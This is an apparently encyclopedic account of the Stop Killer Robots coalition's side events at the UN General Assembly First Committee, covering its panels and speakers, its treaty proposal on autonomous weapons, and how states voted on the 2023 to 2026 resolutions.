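# Stop Killer Robots side events at the UN General Assembly First Committee

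## What are these side events, and why are they held beside the First Committee?

Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons systems. Since 2013 it has taken part in lunchtime panels at United Nations headquarters in New York during the autumn session of the General Assembly's First Committee, where all UN member states discuss disarmament and international security. Diplomats call these panels side events because they are informal meetings held alongside an official session, and they have no power to decide anything. A government usually hosts them. Their intended audience is diplomats who are in New York to negotiate and vote on the Committee's draft resolutions, which have included one on autonomous weapons every year since 2023.

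### The weapons and the proposed treaty

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that uses sensor data to select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated it. UN documents often call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. In its policy position, Stop Killer Robots singles out the period after activation, when the weapon can apply force without anyone's approval. During that period, sensor processing determines what the weapon strikes, and exactly when and where. Human Rights Watch notes in *Killer Robots* that some of these weapons have existed for years, though with limits on how long, where and in what surroundings they operate.

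Much of the military AI in the news falls outside this definition. In its *Frequently asked questions*, Stop Killer Robots excludes software such as Israel's Lavender and the United States' Project Maven, which analyses data and proposes targets but is not itself a weapon. It also excludes fire-control systems that track a target a soldier has chosen and fire on the soldier's command, and weapons that recognise targets automatically but wait for an operator to approve each attack. The campaign concedes, however, that it is hard to verify how much autonomy a given system has.

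That difficulty makes claims about use hard to check. In the same document, whose latest dated event is from November 2023, the campaign knew of no verified case of a weapon choosing its target and attacking without human approval. But by August 2026, Stop Killer Robots wrote in a briefing for governments, *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), that autonomous weapons were reaching the battlefield, and gave Ukraine as an example. The Express Tribune, in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), also reported that countries were already developing and using them.

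The coalition formed in October 2012 and launched publicly in April 2013 as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Human Rights Watch coordinated it until 2021. According to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* page, a steering committee of twelve organisations now leads it, among them Amnesty International, the Dutch peace organisation PAX and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists, ethicists and lawyers. Several of the twelve had worked for earlier weapons treaties, including the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. The coalition had more than 270 member organisations in over 70 countries in October 2025 and now has more than 300.

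The campaign's proposed treaty has two prohibitions and a set of rules. The first prohibition covers weapons that do not allow meaningful human control, the campaign's standard for how far a person must understand, limit and direct a use of force. A weapon would fail that standard if its user could not limit where or how long it operates, or if the type of target could change during an operation without human approval. The second prohibition covers weapons that target people, even where a person is in control. All other autonomous weapons would remain lawful, subject to rules the campaign calls positive obligations. Users would have to understand the weapon and the setting well enough to predict its effects, and it could operate only for a limited time and within a limited area.

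The campaign asks for a combination of prohibitions and rules, not the total ban that headlines often suggest. It argues that this combination would cover more weapons than a ban alone, and that a clear standard would influence even states that don't join the treaty at first.

Some people defend these weapons by arguing that they could be faster and more precise than soldiers and could keep soldiers out of danger. The campaign replies that people once made similar claims for landmines and cluster munitions. It adds that the law requires commanders to judge whether an attack is necessary and proportionate, which takes an understanding of context that machines lack. The comparison with landmines does not settle whether a particular weapon would be more accurate than a soldier. But the main argument for the prohibition on targeting people is that a machine that processes people through sensors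 treats them as objects, and this objection would apply to an accurate weapon too.

### How the First Committee works

The General Assembly divides its agenda among six main committees, and every member state sits on each of them. The First Committee handles disarmament and international security. Its session lasts about a month. In 2025 it ran from 8 October to 7 November, according to Reaching Critical Will's *The UN General Assembly First Committee on Disarmament and International Security* (2025). Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, follows the Committee closely.

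The United Nations' *Disarmament and International Security (First Committee)* page lists three stages in the session: general debate, thematic discussions and action on drafts. In the general debate, delegations set out their governments' positions across the whole field. The thematic discussions then take one subject at a time. UN News (2018) lists seven clusters, including nuclear weapons, other weapons of mass destruction, outer space, conventional weapons and the disarmament machinery. The United Nations' *Draft indicative timetable for structured discussion of specific subjects* (2023) allotted conventional weapons only one day, 23 October, with a morning and an afternoon meeting.

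Governments also introduce their draft resolutions during the thematic stage. In the last week, the Committee votes on the drafts, and delegations may explain their votes. In 2018, it sent 68 draft resolutions and decisions to the General Assembly.

Draft resolutions that the First Committee approves go to the plenary, the full General Assembly, for the final decision (UN News, *The UN General Assembly's First Committee*). The same states therefore vote twice, usually some weeks apart. For example, the Committee approved the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons on 5 November, and the plenary adopted it on 2 December (Klare, *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*).

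Even then, such a resolution does not legally bind states. According to Old Dominion University's page *First Committee (Disarmament & International Security)*, these resolutions carry political and moral force, and the Committee can request action, while the Security Council can demand it. A resolution can still set up a process, as the 2024 text did when it led to informal talks on autonomous weapons in New York the following May.

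This procedure makes October a useful time to campaign, because disarmament diplomats are in the same building for weeks and draft resolutions circulate before governments vote on them.

### How a side event works

A non-governmental organisation needs a sponsor to hold an event at UN headquarters, under the UN's administrative instruction *Use of space at Headquarters in New York* (2019). The sponsor must be a UN entity, a permanent mission (a country's diplomatic office at the UN), or the observer mission of a non-member state or organisation. One of the sponsor's officials must attend and preside over the whole event. The sponsor also vets the list of participants and any material about the event, is responsible for the content, and pays the costs, including overtime if the event needs staff during the lunch hour. The UN withdraws approval if it finds that a sponsor is acting "only in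 title" for an outside group.

The instruction also states that outside organisations should not use the premises to advance their own aims, except in catering spaces that they can reserve for private functions. The government or UN body that sponsors a conference-room panel calling for a treaty is therefore formally responsible for it, regardless of who proposed the panel and found the speakers. The requirement for a sponsor is older than the 2019 text, since Reaching Critical Will's *Calendar of events for First Committee 2017* (2017) opens with the same condition.

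Most events on that calendar ran from 13:15 to 14:30, between the Committee's morning meetings, which end at 13:00, and its afternoon meetings, which begin at 15:00. Nearly everyone wants this slot, so panels compete with each other. When the campaign and Mexico held a panel on 16 October 2017, two others took place at the same time, one of them with testimony from survivors of the atomic bombings. Official meetings take precedence over side events, and the UN may cancel a booking if the Committee's schedule changes.

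Organisers announce a side event with a flyer that gives the title, room, time and speakers. Stop Killer Robots' *Inflection Point at the CCW* (2026) is a typical flyer, although it is for a different UN meeting, in Geneva. It invited delegates to a room in the Palais des Nations from 13:15 to 14:30 on 4 March 2026 to hear diplomats from Austria, Pakistan and Brazil, with a campaign staff member as moderator. The audience asks questions after the speakers finish, and then people return to the official meeting. Participants do not vote or agree on a text at these events.

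Side events also have no official transcript, since the UN webcasts and publishes verbatim records of only the First Committee's formal meetings. The United Nations' *Guidelines for Side Events* (2025), written for its yearly forum on sustainable development, likewise place them "outside the official programme". Information about past panels therefore comes mostly from flyers, calendars and the organisers' own accounts. Reaching Critical Will relies on organisers to send in their events and describes its *Calendar of events for First Committee 2025* (2025) as indicative, so the calendar can have gaps, and an event's absence from it is weak evidence that the event did not take place.

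The campaign is also not the only organiser of events on this subject. UNODA, in *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*, describes one that the Netherlands held on 23 October 2025, at which the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Geneva expert talks reported on their progress. (UNODA is the UN's disarmament office.)

The campaign also addresses the Committee directly. On 17 October 2025, Yanitra Kumaraguru read a statement of about 500 words on its behalf. She called for urgent negotiations on a treaty and told states committed to action that they "must support this resolution", referring to the draft then before the Committee (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). The campaign had endorsed the previous year's draft in much the same way (Stop Killer Robots, 2024). These statements are part of the official proceedings and reach every delegation in the room, but they last only a few minutes and leave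 no time for discussion.

A panel allows more exchange than the formal debate usually does. Reaching Critical Will calls discussion in the Committee "largely static", because delegates generally have to follow positions set by their capitals and seldom respond to one another. Diplomats at a lunchtime panel have the same instructions, but they have time to ask what a phrase in a draft means, or to hear from a lawyer or an engineer who represents no government.

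### Why New York as well as Geneva

Most of the detailed international work on autonomous weapons takes place in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty whose protocols restrict particular kinds of weapon. States have discussed autonomous weapons there since 2014, and the CCW has a Group of Governmental Experts on the subject. The Convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging the nature of that instrument (United Nations, 2025). The group could therefore draft at length without any commitment that the result would become a treaty.

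Human Rights Watch (2024) accuses a handful of major military powers of exploiting the consensus rule to repeatedly block proposals for negotiations. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, calls the rule a "single-party veto". The rule applies to procedure as well as substance. Rauf says Russia blocked the opening session of the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026 in a dispute over the European Union's speaking rights. The conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

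An advantage of consensus is that a text every party accepted would have the support of the United States and Russia. Deen names them as the main opponents of a binding treaty, and a majority of states cannot compel them to join one.

Unlike the CCW, the General Assembly includes all 193 UN member states, more than sixty of which are not parties to the CCW, and it can adopt a resolution by vote over the objections of a military power. The campaign emphasizes this wider membership. When the May 2025 talks opened in New York, Stop Killer Robots (2025) welcomed them as an opportunity "for all states to be heard", arguing that autonomous weapons would affect countries with no part in the Geneva discussions. Human Rights Watch reported in *UN* (2025) that officials from 96 countries attended. That is about half of the UN's members.

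Meeting in New York also gives the campaign some leverage over the CCW talks in Geneva. At a CCW consultation in June 2019, the campaign warned that willing states would "move down another path" if the parties would not negotiate a treaty there (Human Rights Watch, 2019). A majority in the General Assembly makes that warning more credible, though it does not by itself create a treaty.

The CCW has a majority procedure of its own, so the difference between the two forums is not absolute. In its August 2026 briefing, Stop Killer Robots pointed to Article 8 of the Convention, under which a state or group of states may submit a written proposal to negotiate a new protocol. If at least 65 parties agree, the UN Secretary-General convenes a negotiating conference open to all states. The campaign told governments that starting negotiations mattered more than the choice of forum.

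Timing also connects the forums. The Geneva experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, and the First Committee met between then and the CCW's decision-making conference in November. In its briefing, the campaign asked states to use the First Committee session to declare their support for negotiations and their intention to begin them urgently, before they returned to a forum where one objection could block negotiations.

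## Who has hosted, spoken at and attended the events?

Stop Killer Robots announced or held a panel at every First Committee session from 2013 to 2019. It is unclear whether the campaign has organised any since, although governments and research institutes have kept holding events on autonomous weapons.

| Date | Title | Government involved | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 October 2013 | Not known | None named | Jody Williams, Noel Sharkey, Richard Moyes |
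| 21 October 2014 | Addressing Concerns Over Fully Autonomous Weapons | Croatia (host) | Jody Williams, Ryan Gariepy, Miriam Struyk |
| 20 October 2015 | Addressing Concerns Over Fully Autonomous Weapons | Costa Rica (introduction) | Announced: Toby Walsh, Mary Wareham, Ian Kerr, Richard Moyes |
| 14 October 2016 | Not known | Pakistan (introduction) | Mary Wareham, Stuart Russell, Steve Goose |
| 16 October 2017 | Not known | Mexico (co-organiser) | Not known |
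| 17 October 2018 | Retaining Meaningful Human Control of Weapons Systems | Austria (co-organiser) | Lucy Suchman, Branka Marijan, Michael Klare |
| 21 October 2019 | The urgent need for a treaty to retain meaningful human control (shortened) | None named | Announced: Jody Williams, Yoshua Bengio, Mariana Sanz |

### 2013: the first briefings

Jody Williams, who shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for the campaign against landmines, spoke about killer robots at the UN some months before the First Committee met. The Nation's *UN Takes on Disarmament's Next Frontier* dates the briefing to 6 June 2013, about six weeks after the public launch of Stop Killer Robots. The Swiss government and a section of the UN's public information department sponsored it. The briefing was about preventing war in general, but autonomous weapons came up in the discussion. Williams told the audience that "the greatest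 threat in the future is from killer robots".

The campaign's own panel followed on 21 October, during the First Committee session. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaigning at the UN in New York*, Williams spoke again, and Noel Sharkey of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control presented a statement in which 272 scientists in 37 countries urged governments to keep human judgment in decisions about targets and the use of force. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, discussed the problem of definition and suggested that states look at existing autonomous weapons to work out what "meaningful" or "adequate" human control would require.

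Diplomats used the discussion to explain their countries' positions. Egypt's delegate read out the country's First Committee statement, which asked for regulations before anyone developed or deployed such weapons. France said it was already consulting other states about a mandate for talks in Geneva, which it would propose to the CCW in November, so the proposal did not originate with the panel. The talks began the following May.

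A day later, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) held a separate event with Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. He had called for a moratorium in a report earlier that year. At the event, he said that no single forum could deal with every aspect of the subject, and that governments could still debate this technology before anyone used it, which they had not done with nuclear weapons.

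The campaign counted at least 19 states at one or both of these events, so fewer may have attended its own panel. Michael Meier, who headed the United States delegation, went to both.

### 2014 to 2016: a robotics company and AI researchers

Croatia hosted the 2014 panel, and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, then the campaign's coordinator, moderated it. *UN Side Meeting in New York on Autonomous Weapons* (2014), a short notice from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists the speakers as Williams, Miriam Struyk of PAX and Ryan Gariepy, chief technology officer of the Canadian company Clearpath Robotics. One topic was how robotics companies that work for the defence sector should approach military autonomy. Gariepy had experience with this question because Clearpath had pledged that August not to make weaponised robots that "remove humans from the loop".

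The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Support at the United Nations in New York* (2014) reports that about two dozen states attended, including the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Egypt and South Africa, as did the European Union. The campaign's advance notice, *Back to the United Nations in New York* (2014), restricts the briefing to registered UN delegates. Williams and Wareham gave a free talk for the public the evening before at the New School, a university in Manhattan.

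Moyes had also spoken about meaningful human control on 16 October, at an event that UNIDIR held with the Netherlands and Switzerland. The campaign took part but did not organise it.

In 2015 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reused the title but changed the emphasis. Its flyer, *Addressing Concerns Over Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015), listed an introduction by Costa Rica's ambassador, Juan Carlos Mendoza García, and a discussion of that July's open letter, in which AI researchers had called for a ban. Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence in Sydney, had helped draft the letter. The panel was also due to cover research grants from the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works to make AI beneficial. One grant was funding Article 36 and the academic Heather Roff to build a dataset of existing and emerging semi-autonomous weapons, a study similar to the kind Moyes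 had recommended two years earlier.

The flyer lists Walsh as "TBC" (to be confirmed), while a press release from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) names Walsh as the special guest. AzVision's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots warns UN of threat* (2015) quotes Walsh speaking to reporters on the day of the panel. Walsh said that a machine like the Terminator was perhaps 50 years away and was not the present worry. The campaign's experts were warning about cheap drones and "stupid AI" that behaves unpredictably in the real world. This is good evidence that Walsh came to New York, though it does not confirm the rest of the panel.

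The 2016 event is better documented, because Smart (2016) summarised it for the UN's disarmament office. Tehmina Janjua of Pakistan, who was about to preside over the CCW's Review Conference that December, gave the introduction. Janjua was a practical choice because the conference would decide how the Geneva talks continued. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch asked for four weeks of preparatory talks in Geneva, leading to formal negotiations on a pre-emptive ban. He also praised the United States for having a national policy on autonomous weapons and urged other states to write one.

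Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, addressed the argument that autonomous weapons would only follow commands and could not start military campaigns. He compared them to chess programs, which calculate what to capture. A chess program does not decide to start a game either, so the comparison applies more to how a weapon would pick targets during an attack than to who starts one. Russell said the weapons would attract some states because they cost much less than a trained army, and he argued for banning them as states had banned biological and chemical weapons.

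### 2017 to 2019: stalled talks and a call for a treaty

The Review Conference created the Group of Governmental Experts, but the group's first meeting almost did not take place. Wareham (2018) explains in *Report on Activities* that the CCW's president postponed the April 2017 session to August, then cancelled it because states had not paid their contributions. Brazil, which owed most of the money, paid later that year, and the experts met in November.

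The panel with Mexico on 16 October 2017 covered the "faltering diplomatic process" and the need for states to move faster. Its speakers are not known. During the same session, campaigners met Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, and delegations including France, Germany and New Zealand.

UNODA's account of the panel with Austria is the fullest for any of the panels. It gives the date as 17 October, without a year. The year is 2018, since the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *UN head calls for a ban* (2018) reports an event with Austria on that date, with speakers from the same three organisations. Wareham and the Austrian ambassador Thomas Hajnoczi co-chaired the panel.

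Lucy Suchman, of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, argued that meaningful human control requires people to deliberate about a target before every attack. That appears stricter than the campaign's current proposal, which would still allow some weapons to select targets within limits of time and place. Suchman wanted the CCW to negotiate the treaty.

Branka Marijan of Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace organisation, accepted that autonomous weapons might be more precise, but said this would make states more willing to fight: "It will make war cheaper." Better engineering would not answer this objection, because it applies even if the weapons work well. The objection relies on a prediction about how governments would behave, and UNODA's summary records no evidence for that prediction.

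Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, doubted that machines could apply the laws of war in split-second decisions. He also raised the risk that autonomous weapons could undermine mutually assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because it expects devastating retaliation.

An audience member complained that some states were denying they were developing such weapons, and that the Geneva talks largely left out drones. Suchman thought the talks should include drones, because they raise the same difficulty of telling combatants from civilians. Asked what could complement a treaty, Marijan suggested regulations and codes of conduct from the technology community. Wareham advised the diplomats present to state their views in the First Committee, support a negotiating mandate at the CCW and develop policies at home.

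The main evidence for 2019 is a flyer, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *The urgent need for a treaty to retain meaningful human control* (2019). It advertises Williams; Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who had just shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; and Mariana Sanz, a design student from Bogotá who had learned about the subject at a Scout jamboree that summer. Nakamitsu was to give the introduction, subject to confirmation. The flyer names no host mission, although UN rules would have required a sponsor.

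UNODA's *The urgent need for a treaty to retain meaningful human control* (2019) is a bare listing with the same title as the flyer. It is dated 23 October, two days after the date on the flyer, but that may be when the office posted it. A photograph published by Human Rights Watch shows that the campaign also gave a press briefing at the UN that month. None of these sources establishes that Bengio or Williams spoke on the panel.

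### Who was in the room

The only lists of attending states are the campaign's own, and they cover three of the seven years. In 2018 it named only Brazil, Ecuador, France, New Zealand and Portugal, but said there were others. France is the only country on all three lists. The United States is on those for 2013 and 2014. Russia, China and Israel are on none, but the lists are incomplete, so their diplomats may have attended.

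Even in the better-attended years, little more than a tenth of the UN's member states were present, so the panels reached only a minority of the delegations that would later vote on resolutions. Some of the governments present were sceptical of a treaty.

Most of the governments that sponsored the events were sympathetic to the campaign. Costa Rica, Pakistan, Mexico and Austria all supported a ban by the end of 2018. This is to be expected, because the sponsor of a UN side event is responsible for its content.

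### After 2019

It is unclear whether the campaign held a panel in 2020 or 2021. Reaching Critical Will's *Calendar of events for First Committee 2022* (2022) lists no campaign event and no event with autonomous weapons in its title. The closest events are a briefing on responsible AI and a day-long conference on AI and security, both involving UNIDIR. These calendars have gaps, but this omission is slightly stronger evidence than usual that there was no campaign event, because the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which runs Reaching Critical Will, belongs to the campaign and would probably have known of one.

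Autonomous weapons returned to the programme in 2023, the year of the first General Assembly resolution on them. Reaching Critical Will's *Calendar of events for First Committee 2023* (2023) lists two panels, with only the Austrian and Belgian missions as organisers. Austria held one on 17 October about the obstacles to human control of autonomous weapons and ways to overcome them, and Belgium held "Autonomous weapons: state positions and trends in weapons systems" on 18 October. Austria held another, "Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Challenge of Regulation", on 16 October 2024, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Calendar of events for First Committee 2024* (2024).

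The evidence does not support counting these three as campaign events, despite the earlier partnership with Austria. The calendars list non-governmental co-organisers for other events. For instance, PAX is listed with UNIDIR, the Netherlands and the Stimson Center as an organiser of a panel on military drones on 18 October 2023. The campaign's absence from the listings for the Austrian and Belgian panels therefore suggests that it was not a formal co-organiser. It is not known whether it helped to plan them or supplied speakers.

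These panels also shared the calendar with more AI events than the early ones did. The 2024 calendar lists at least six other events with artificial intelligence in the title, including one organised by UNIDIR and Microsoft. Their subjects range from nuclear weapons to the misuse of civilian AI. A diplomat interested in military AI could attend several lunchtime events without hearing about a treaty.

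SGI (2024), a member of the coalition, describes #VoteAgainstTheMachine, a day of street protest the campaign held that autumn with participants from Buenos Aires to Soweto to New York. Campaigners in T-shirts carried a human-shaped cardboard figure covered in data and asked passers-by to sign a petition.

The calendar for 2025 again lists no event by the campaign. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), the campaign's own account of that session, mentions none either, which strengthens the case that there was no panel without proving it. Others were active in the last days of October:

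- The Netherlands held the briefing on 23 October by Robert in den Bosch, chair of the Geneva expert group. UNODA reports that several delegates repeated a call for a treaty by the end of 2026, which the International Committee of the Red Cross and the UN Secretary-General had made jointly two years earlier. The chair told them that states still disagreed about the scope of the prohibitions and about whether the rules should be legal or political.
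- The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, or SIPRI, held an event with Germany on 27 October about bias in military AI. The panel had a legal adviser from the Red Cross committee, an Irish official and Ray Acheson, the director of Reaching Critical Will.
- On 28 October SIPRI joined the Netherlands and Switzerland to launch Alexander Blanchard's report *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*. In den Bosch and a Swiss diplomat, Laurent Masmejean, opened it.

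Acheson argued the campaign's side at an event the campaign did not organise. In Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor*, Acheson recalls telling the SIPRI audience that the risks of military AI are inherent in the technology and do not come only from misuse. That directly challenges governments' promises to use it responsibly.

Stop Killer Robots held an event in New York in May 2025, alongside General Assembly consultations on autonomous weapons that were separate from the First Committee. At the event, titled "A hazard to human rights: autonomous weapons systems and digital decision-making", a panel presented a new report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. Campaign members, including Amnesty International and groups from Sri Lanka and Latin America, also spoke in the consultations. It is unclear whether the campaign held an event at the First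 Committee in October 2025. Its March 2026 panel took place in Geneva.

### What the campaign asked for

The record of the campaign's formal statements to the Committee is more continuous than that of its panels. Peter Asaro, who read the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Statement to the UN General Assembly First Committee* (2018), noted that it was the sixth, so the campaign had made one at every session since 2013.

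At first the campaign wanted governments to ban a weapon before it existed. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) traced this aim to its founding meeting in New York in 2012. Its immediate requests were more modest and concerned the Geneva talks. In 2014 it asked the CCW to set up a formal group of experts, spend substantially more than four days on the subject and stop inviting all-male panels. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2017) pointed out that there had been no multilateral UN meeting on the subject since April 2016. In 2018 Asaro asked for negotiations on a new ban treaty.

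The 2019 statement changed the design of that treaty. Marta Kosmyna, who worked for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in Silicon Valley, still described the coalition as seeking a pre-emptive ban. But the treaty the campaign now outlined would prohibit weapons without meaningful human control and regulate the rest, as the present proposal does. The campaign said this was to keep problematic technology from escaping regulation. Kosmyna also blamed a few military powers, chiefly Russia and the United States, for holding back the CCW, and told the Committee that it was time to look for "a new pathway forward".

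By October 2022 Stop Killer Robots had stopped using the word "pre-emptive". It now cited "mounting evidence" that armies were using autonomous weapons in current conflicts, which would have made the old wording hard to defend. It complained that the Geneva experts' latest report had lost all its substance. It also welcomed a pledge by six robotics companies not to weaponise their general-purpose robots. Clearpath, whose technology chief had spoken at the 2014 panel, was one of the six.

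From 2023 the Committee had its own resolution on autonomous weapons, so the campaign could ask delegates for their votes. In 2024 Stop Killer Robots urged every state to vote for the draft and repeated its demand for a treaty. In its 2025 statement it again asked for votes and singled out weapons that target people as a concern, which it had not done in its 2019 outline.

By August 2026 the demand was more specific. Stop Killer Robots (2026) asked governments for a mandate to negotiate a legal instrument within a fixed time, and considered one year enough. It also wanted the negotiators to consider a prohibition on anti-personnel systems, which the Geneva experts were not discussing.

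## What have the General Assembly resolutions since 2023 asked for, and how did states vote?

In 2022, 70 states made a joint statement on autonomous weapons at the First Committee, a year before the committee first voted on a draft resolution about them. The Austrian ambassador Kmentt (2026), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini Symposium*, describes the statement as the forerunner of the resolution, which Austria and partners from several regions tabled in autumn 2023.

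The resolutions give a fuller picture of where governments stand than the joint statement does, because a vote also records opponents and abstainers. The statement listed only its supporters, a little over a third of the UN's members, and states that disagreed could stay off it without explanation. The General Assembly adopted one resolution a year from 2023 to 2025, and the First Committee approved a fourth in October 2026. None of the first three opened treaty negotiations.

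The table gives votes in the order for, against, abstaining.

| Year | Draft and resolution | Main request | First Committee | Plenary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | L.56, later 78/241 | A report on states' views | 164-5-8 (1 November) | 152-4-11 (22 December) |
| 2024 | L.77, later 79/62 | Two days of consultations in New York | 161-3-13 (5 November) | 166-3-15 (2 December) |
| 2025 | L.41, later 80/57 | Completion of the draft elements in Geneva | 156-5-8 (6 November) | 164-6-7 (1 December) |
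| 2026 | Not known | Not known | 163 for; others not known | Not known |

### 2023: a report on states' views

Austria led the first resolution. Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) lists 43 sponsors, including Germany, Italy, Mexico, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Sri Lanka. Kmentt also counts Brazil among the countries that tabled the text, but Brazil is not on the campaign's list.

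The resolution stressed an "urgent need" to address the concerns that autonomous weapons raise, but its practical requests were modest. It asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of member and observer states on how to address those concerns and on the role of people in the use of force. His report would also include the views of the International Committee of the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry. The Assembly also put the subject on its agenda for the following year, so supporters could bring a second resolution then.

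Before the vote, Stop Killer Robots described the draft as a request for views in a set of questions and answers, *UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2023). After the vote, the campaign called the resolution a step forward but regretted that it did not call for negotiations.

In committee, Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against the 2023 resolution on lethal autonomous weapons. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained. Egypt voted in favour and said that an algorithm must not have full control over decisions to kill or harm people, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). In the plenary vote seven weeks later, Niger abstained instead of voting against, and Madagascar and South Sudan also abstained.

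The Secretary-General published the report on 1 July 2024. WFUNA's *WIMUN New York 2026 Study Guide* (2025), written for a student simulation of the First Committee, reproduces the report's summary. The report covers definitions, the challenges and possible benefits of the weapons, the existing talks and possible next steps, and ends with the Secretary-General's conclusions. It summarises governments' submissions "without prejudice to their individual positions", so it did not create an agreed position. Klare reports that many governments and non-governmental organisations complained in their submissions that the expert group in Geneva had made no notable progress after years of discussion.

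### 2024: two days of talks

The second resolution set up two days of informal consultations in New York in 2025 to discuss that report. They were open to all member and observer states, international organisations, campaigners, scientists and companies. The consultations were the main advance on the 2023 resolution because states outside the CCW could take part on the same terms as its parties.

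In the consultations, states were to consider the report "in full complementarity with" the work of the Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva and in a way that supported that group's mandate. They could also raise proposals that the experts had not discussed in detail. The stated purpose was to improve understanding of the issues, so participants had no authority to draft a treaty.

Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) blames a small number of unnamed "highly-militarised states" for demanding changes that significantly reduced the resolution's scope. The campaign also called it "extremely disappointing" that the text did not reflect what it described as the majority's clear wish to launch negotiations. It still saw some use in the consultations because they could cover ethics and human rights, which were not the main focus in Geneva.

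Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the resolution both times. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) correctly presents the 166 plenary votes in favour as a record, but the increase from 2023 looks large because that year's plenary vote was unusually low. In committee, the resolution had received three fewer votes in favour than the 2023 resolution.

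### The consultations of May 2025

The consultations took place on 12 and 13 May 2025, and 96 countries attended. Since 166 states had voted for the resolution that created the meeting, at least 70 of its supporters did not attend. Small missions in New York have few disarmament staff, so some states may have been absent for reasons other than indifference. Still, the gap suggests that a vote in favour is a weak guide to how much effort a government will make.

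The consultations, which Human Rights Watch had described in advance as "a new forum" under UN auspices, consisted of a single meeting. States had the Secretary-General's report, which covered legal, ethical, humanitarian, security and technological questions. Afterwards, Stop Killer Robots urged states to meet again in New York under the General Assembly and to prepare a more ambitious resolution with the goal of negotiating a treaty in 2026.

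Neither happened that autumn. In the 2025 resolution, the Assembly noted the consultations "with appreciation" and encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges", but it did not schedule any. Stop Killer Robots pointed out that this wording did not specify the exchanges' form or purpose.

### 2025: back to Geneva

The third resolution concentrated on the CCW. When it introduced the draft, Austria told the Committee that a legal framework "with clear red lines" remained a priority. The draft itself asked for less than that. The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), has four operative paragraphs, the part of a resolution that contains its decisions and requests:

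1. The Assembly underlines that the subject needs a comprehensive and inclusive multilateral approach, and encourages further exchanges.
2. It stresses the urgent need to address autonomous weapons within the aims of the CCW, and to persuade more states to join that convention.
3. It calls on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the experts' set of elements for an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations".
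4. It puts autonomous weapons on the agenda for the 2026 session.

Of the operative paragraphs, only the third mentions negotiations. It sets no date for them, does not say that they should lead to a treaty, and leaves the work with a body in which any party can block the next step.

The preamble also became more cautious in places. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), which 166 states voted for, noted the Secretary-General's repeated calls "to urgently conclude negotiations" on a legally binding instrument. The 2025 resolution noted calls to "commence" them and added the Secretary-General's remark that the CCW's work was "moving in the right direction". The 2024 resolution also listed international criminal law, under which courts try individuals for war crimes, among the bodies of law that apply to autonomous weapons. The 2025 resolution left it out, though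 the omission does not change the law.

In its 2025 resolution, the Assembly stressed "the importance of the role of humans in the use of force" but did not mention meaningful human control, the campaign's central standard. A government can accept the Assembly's wording without agreeing on how much control a person must have. The Assembly also reaffirmed the existing legal rule that states must not use any weapon that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, and recognised that new technologies could help to protect civilians in certain circumstances.

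The campaign saw a purpose in this restraint, describing the resolution as an attempt to support the expert group's mandate without prejudging the result. The Assembly called the rolling text, the draft elements that the group's chair has revised since 2024, a "significant milestone". That gave the text political backing from outside the CCW a few months before the group's final sessions.

### Who sponsored the resolutions

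The group of sponsors changed more than the vote totals did. The campaign lists 43 sponsors in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 31 in 2025. Fifteen of the 2023 sponsors were NATO members, including Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Norway. Of those fifteen, only Belgium, Croatia and Norway were sponsors in 2024, and only Belgium was in 2025.

Latin American countries became more prominent among the sponsors over the same period. Brazil became a sponsor in 2024, and Colombia, Cuba and Venezuela followed in 2025. Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, the Philippines and Switzerland were among the sponsors of all three resolutions.

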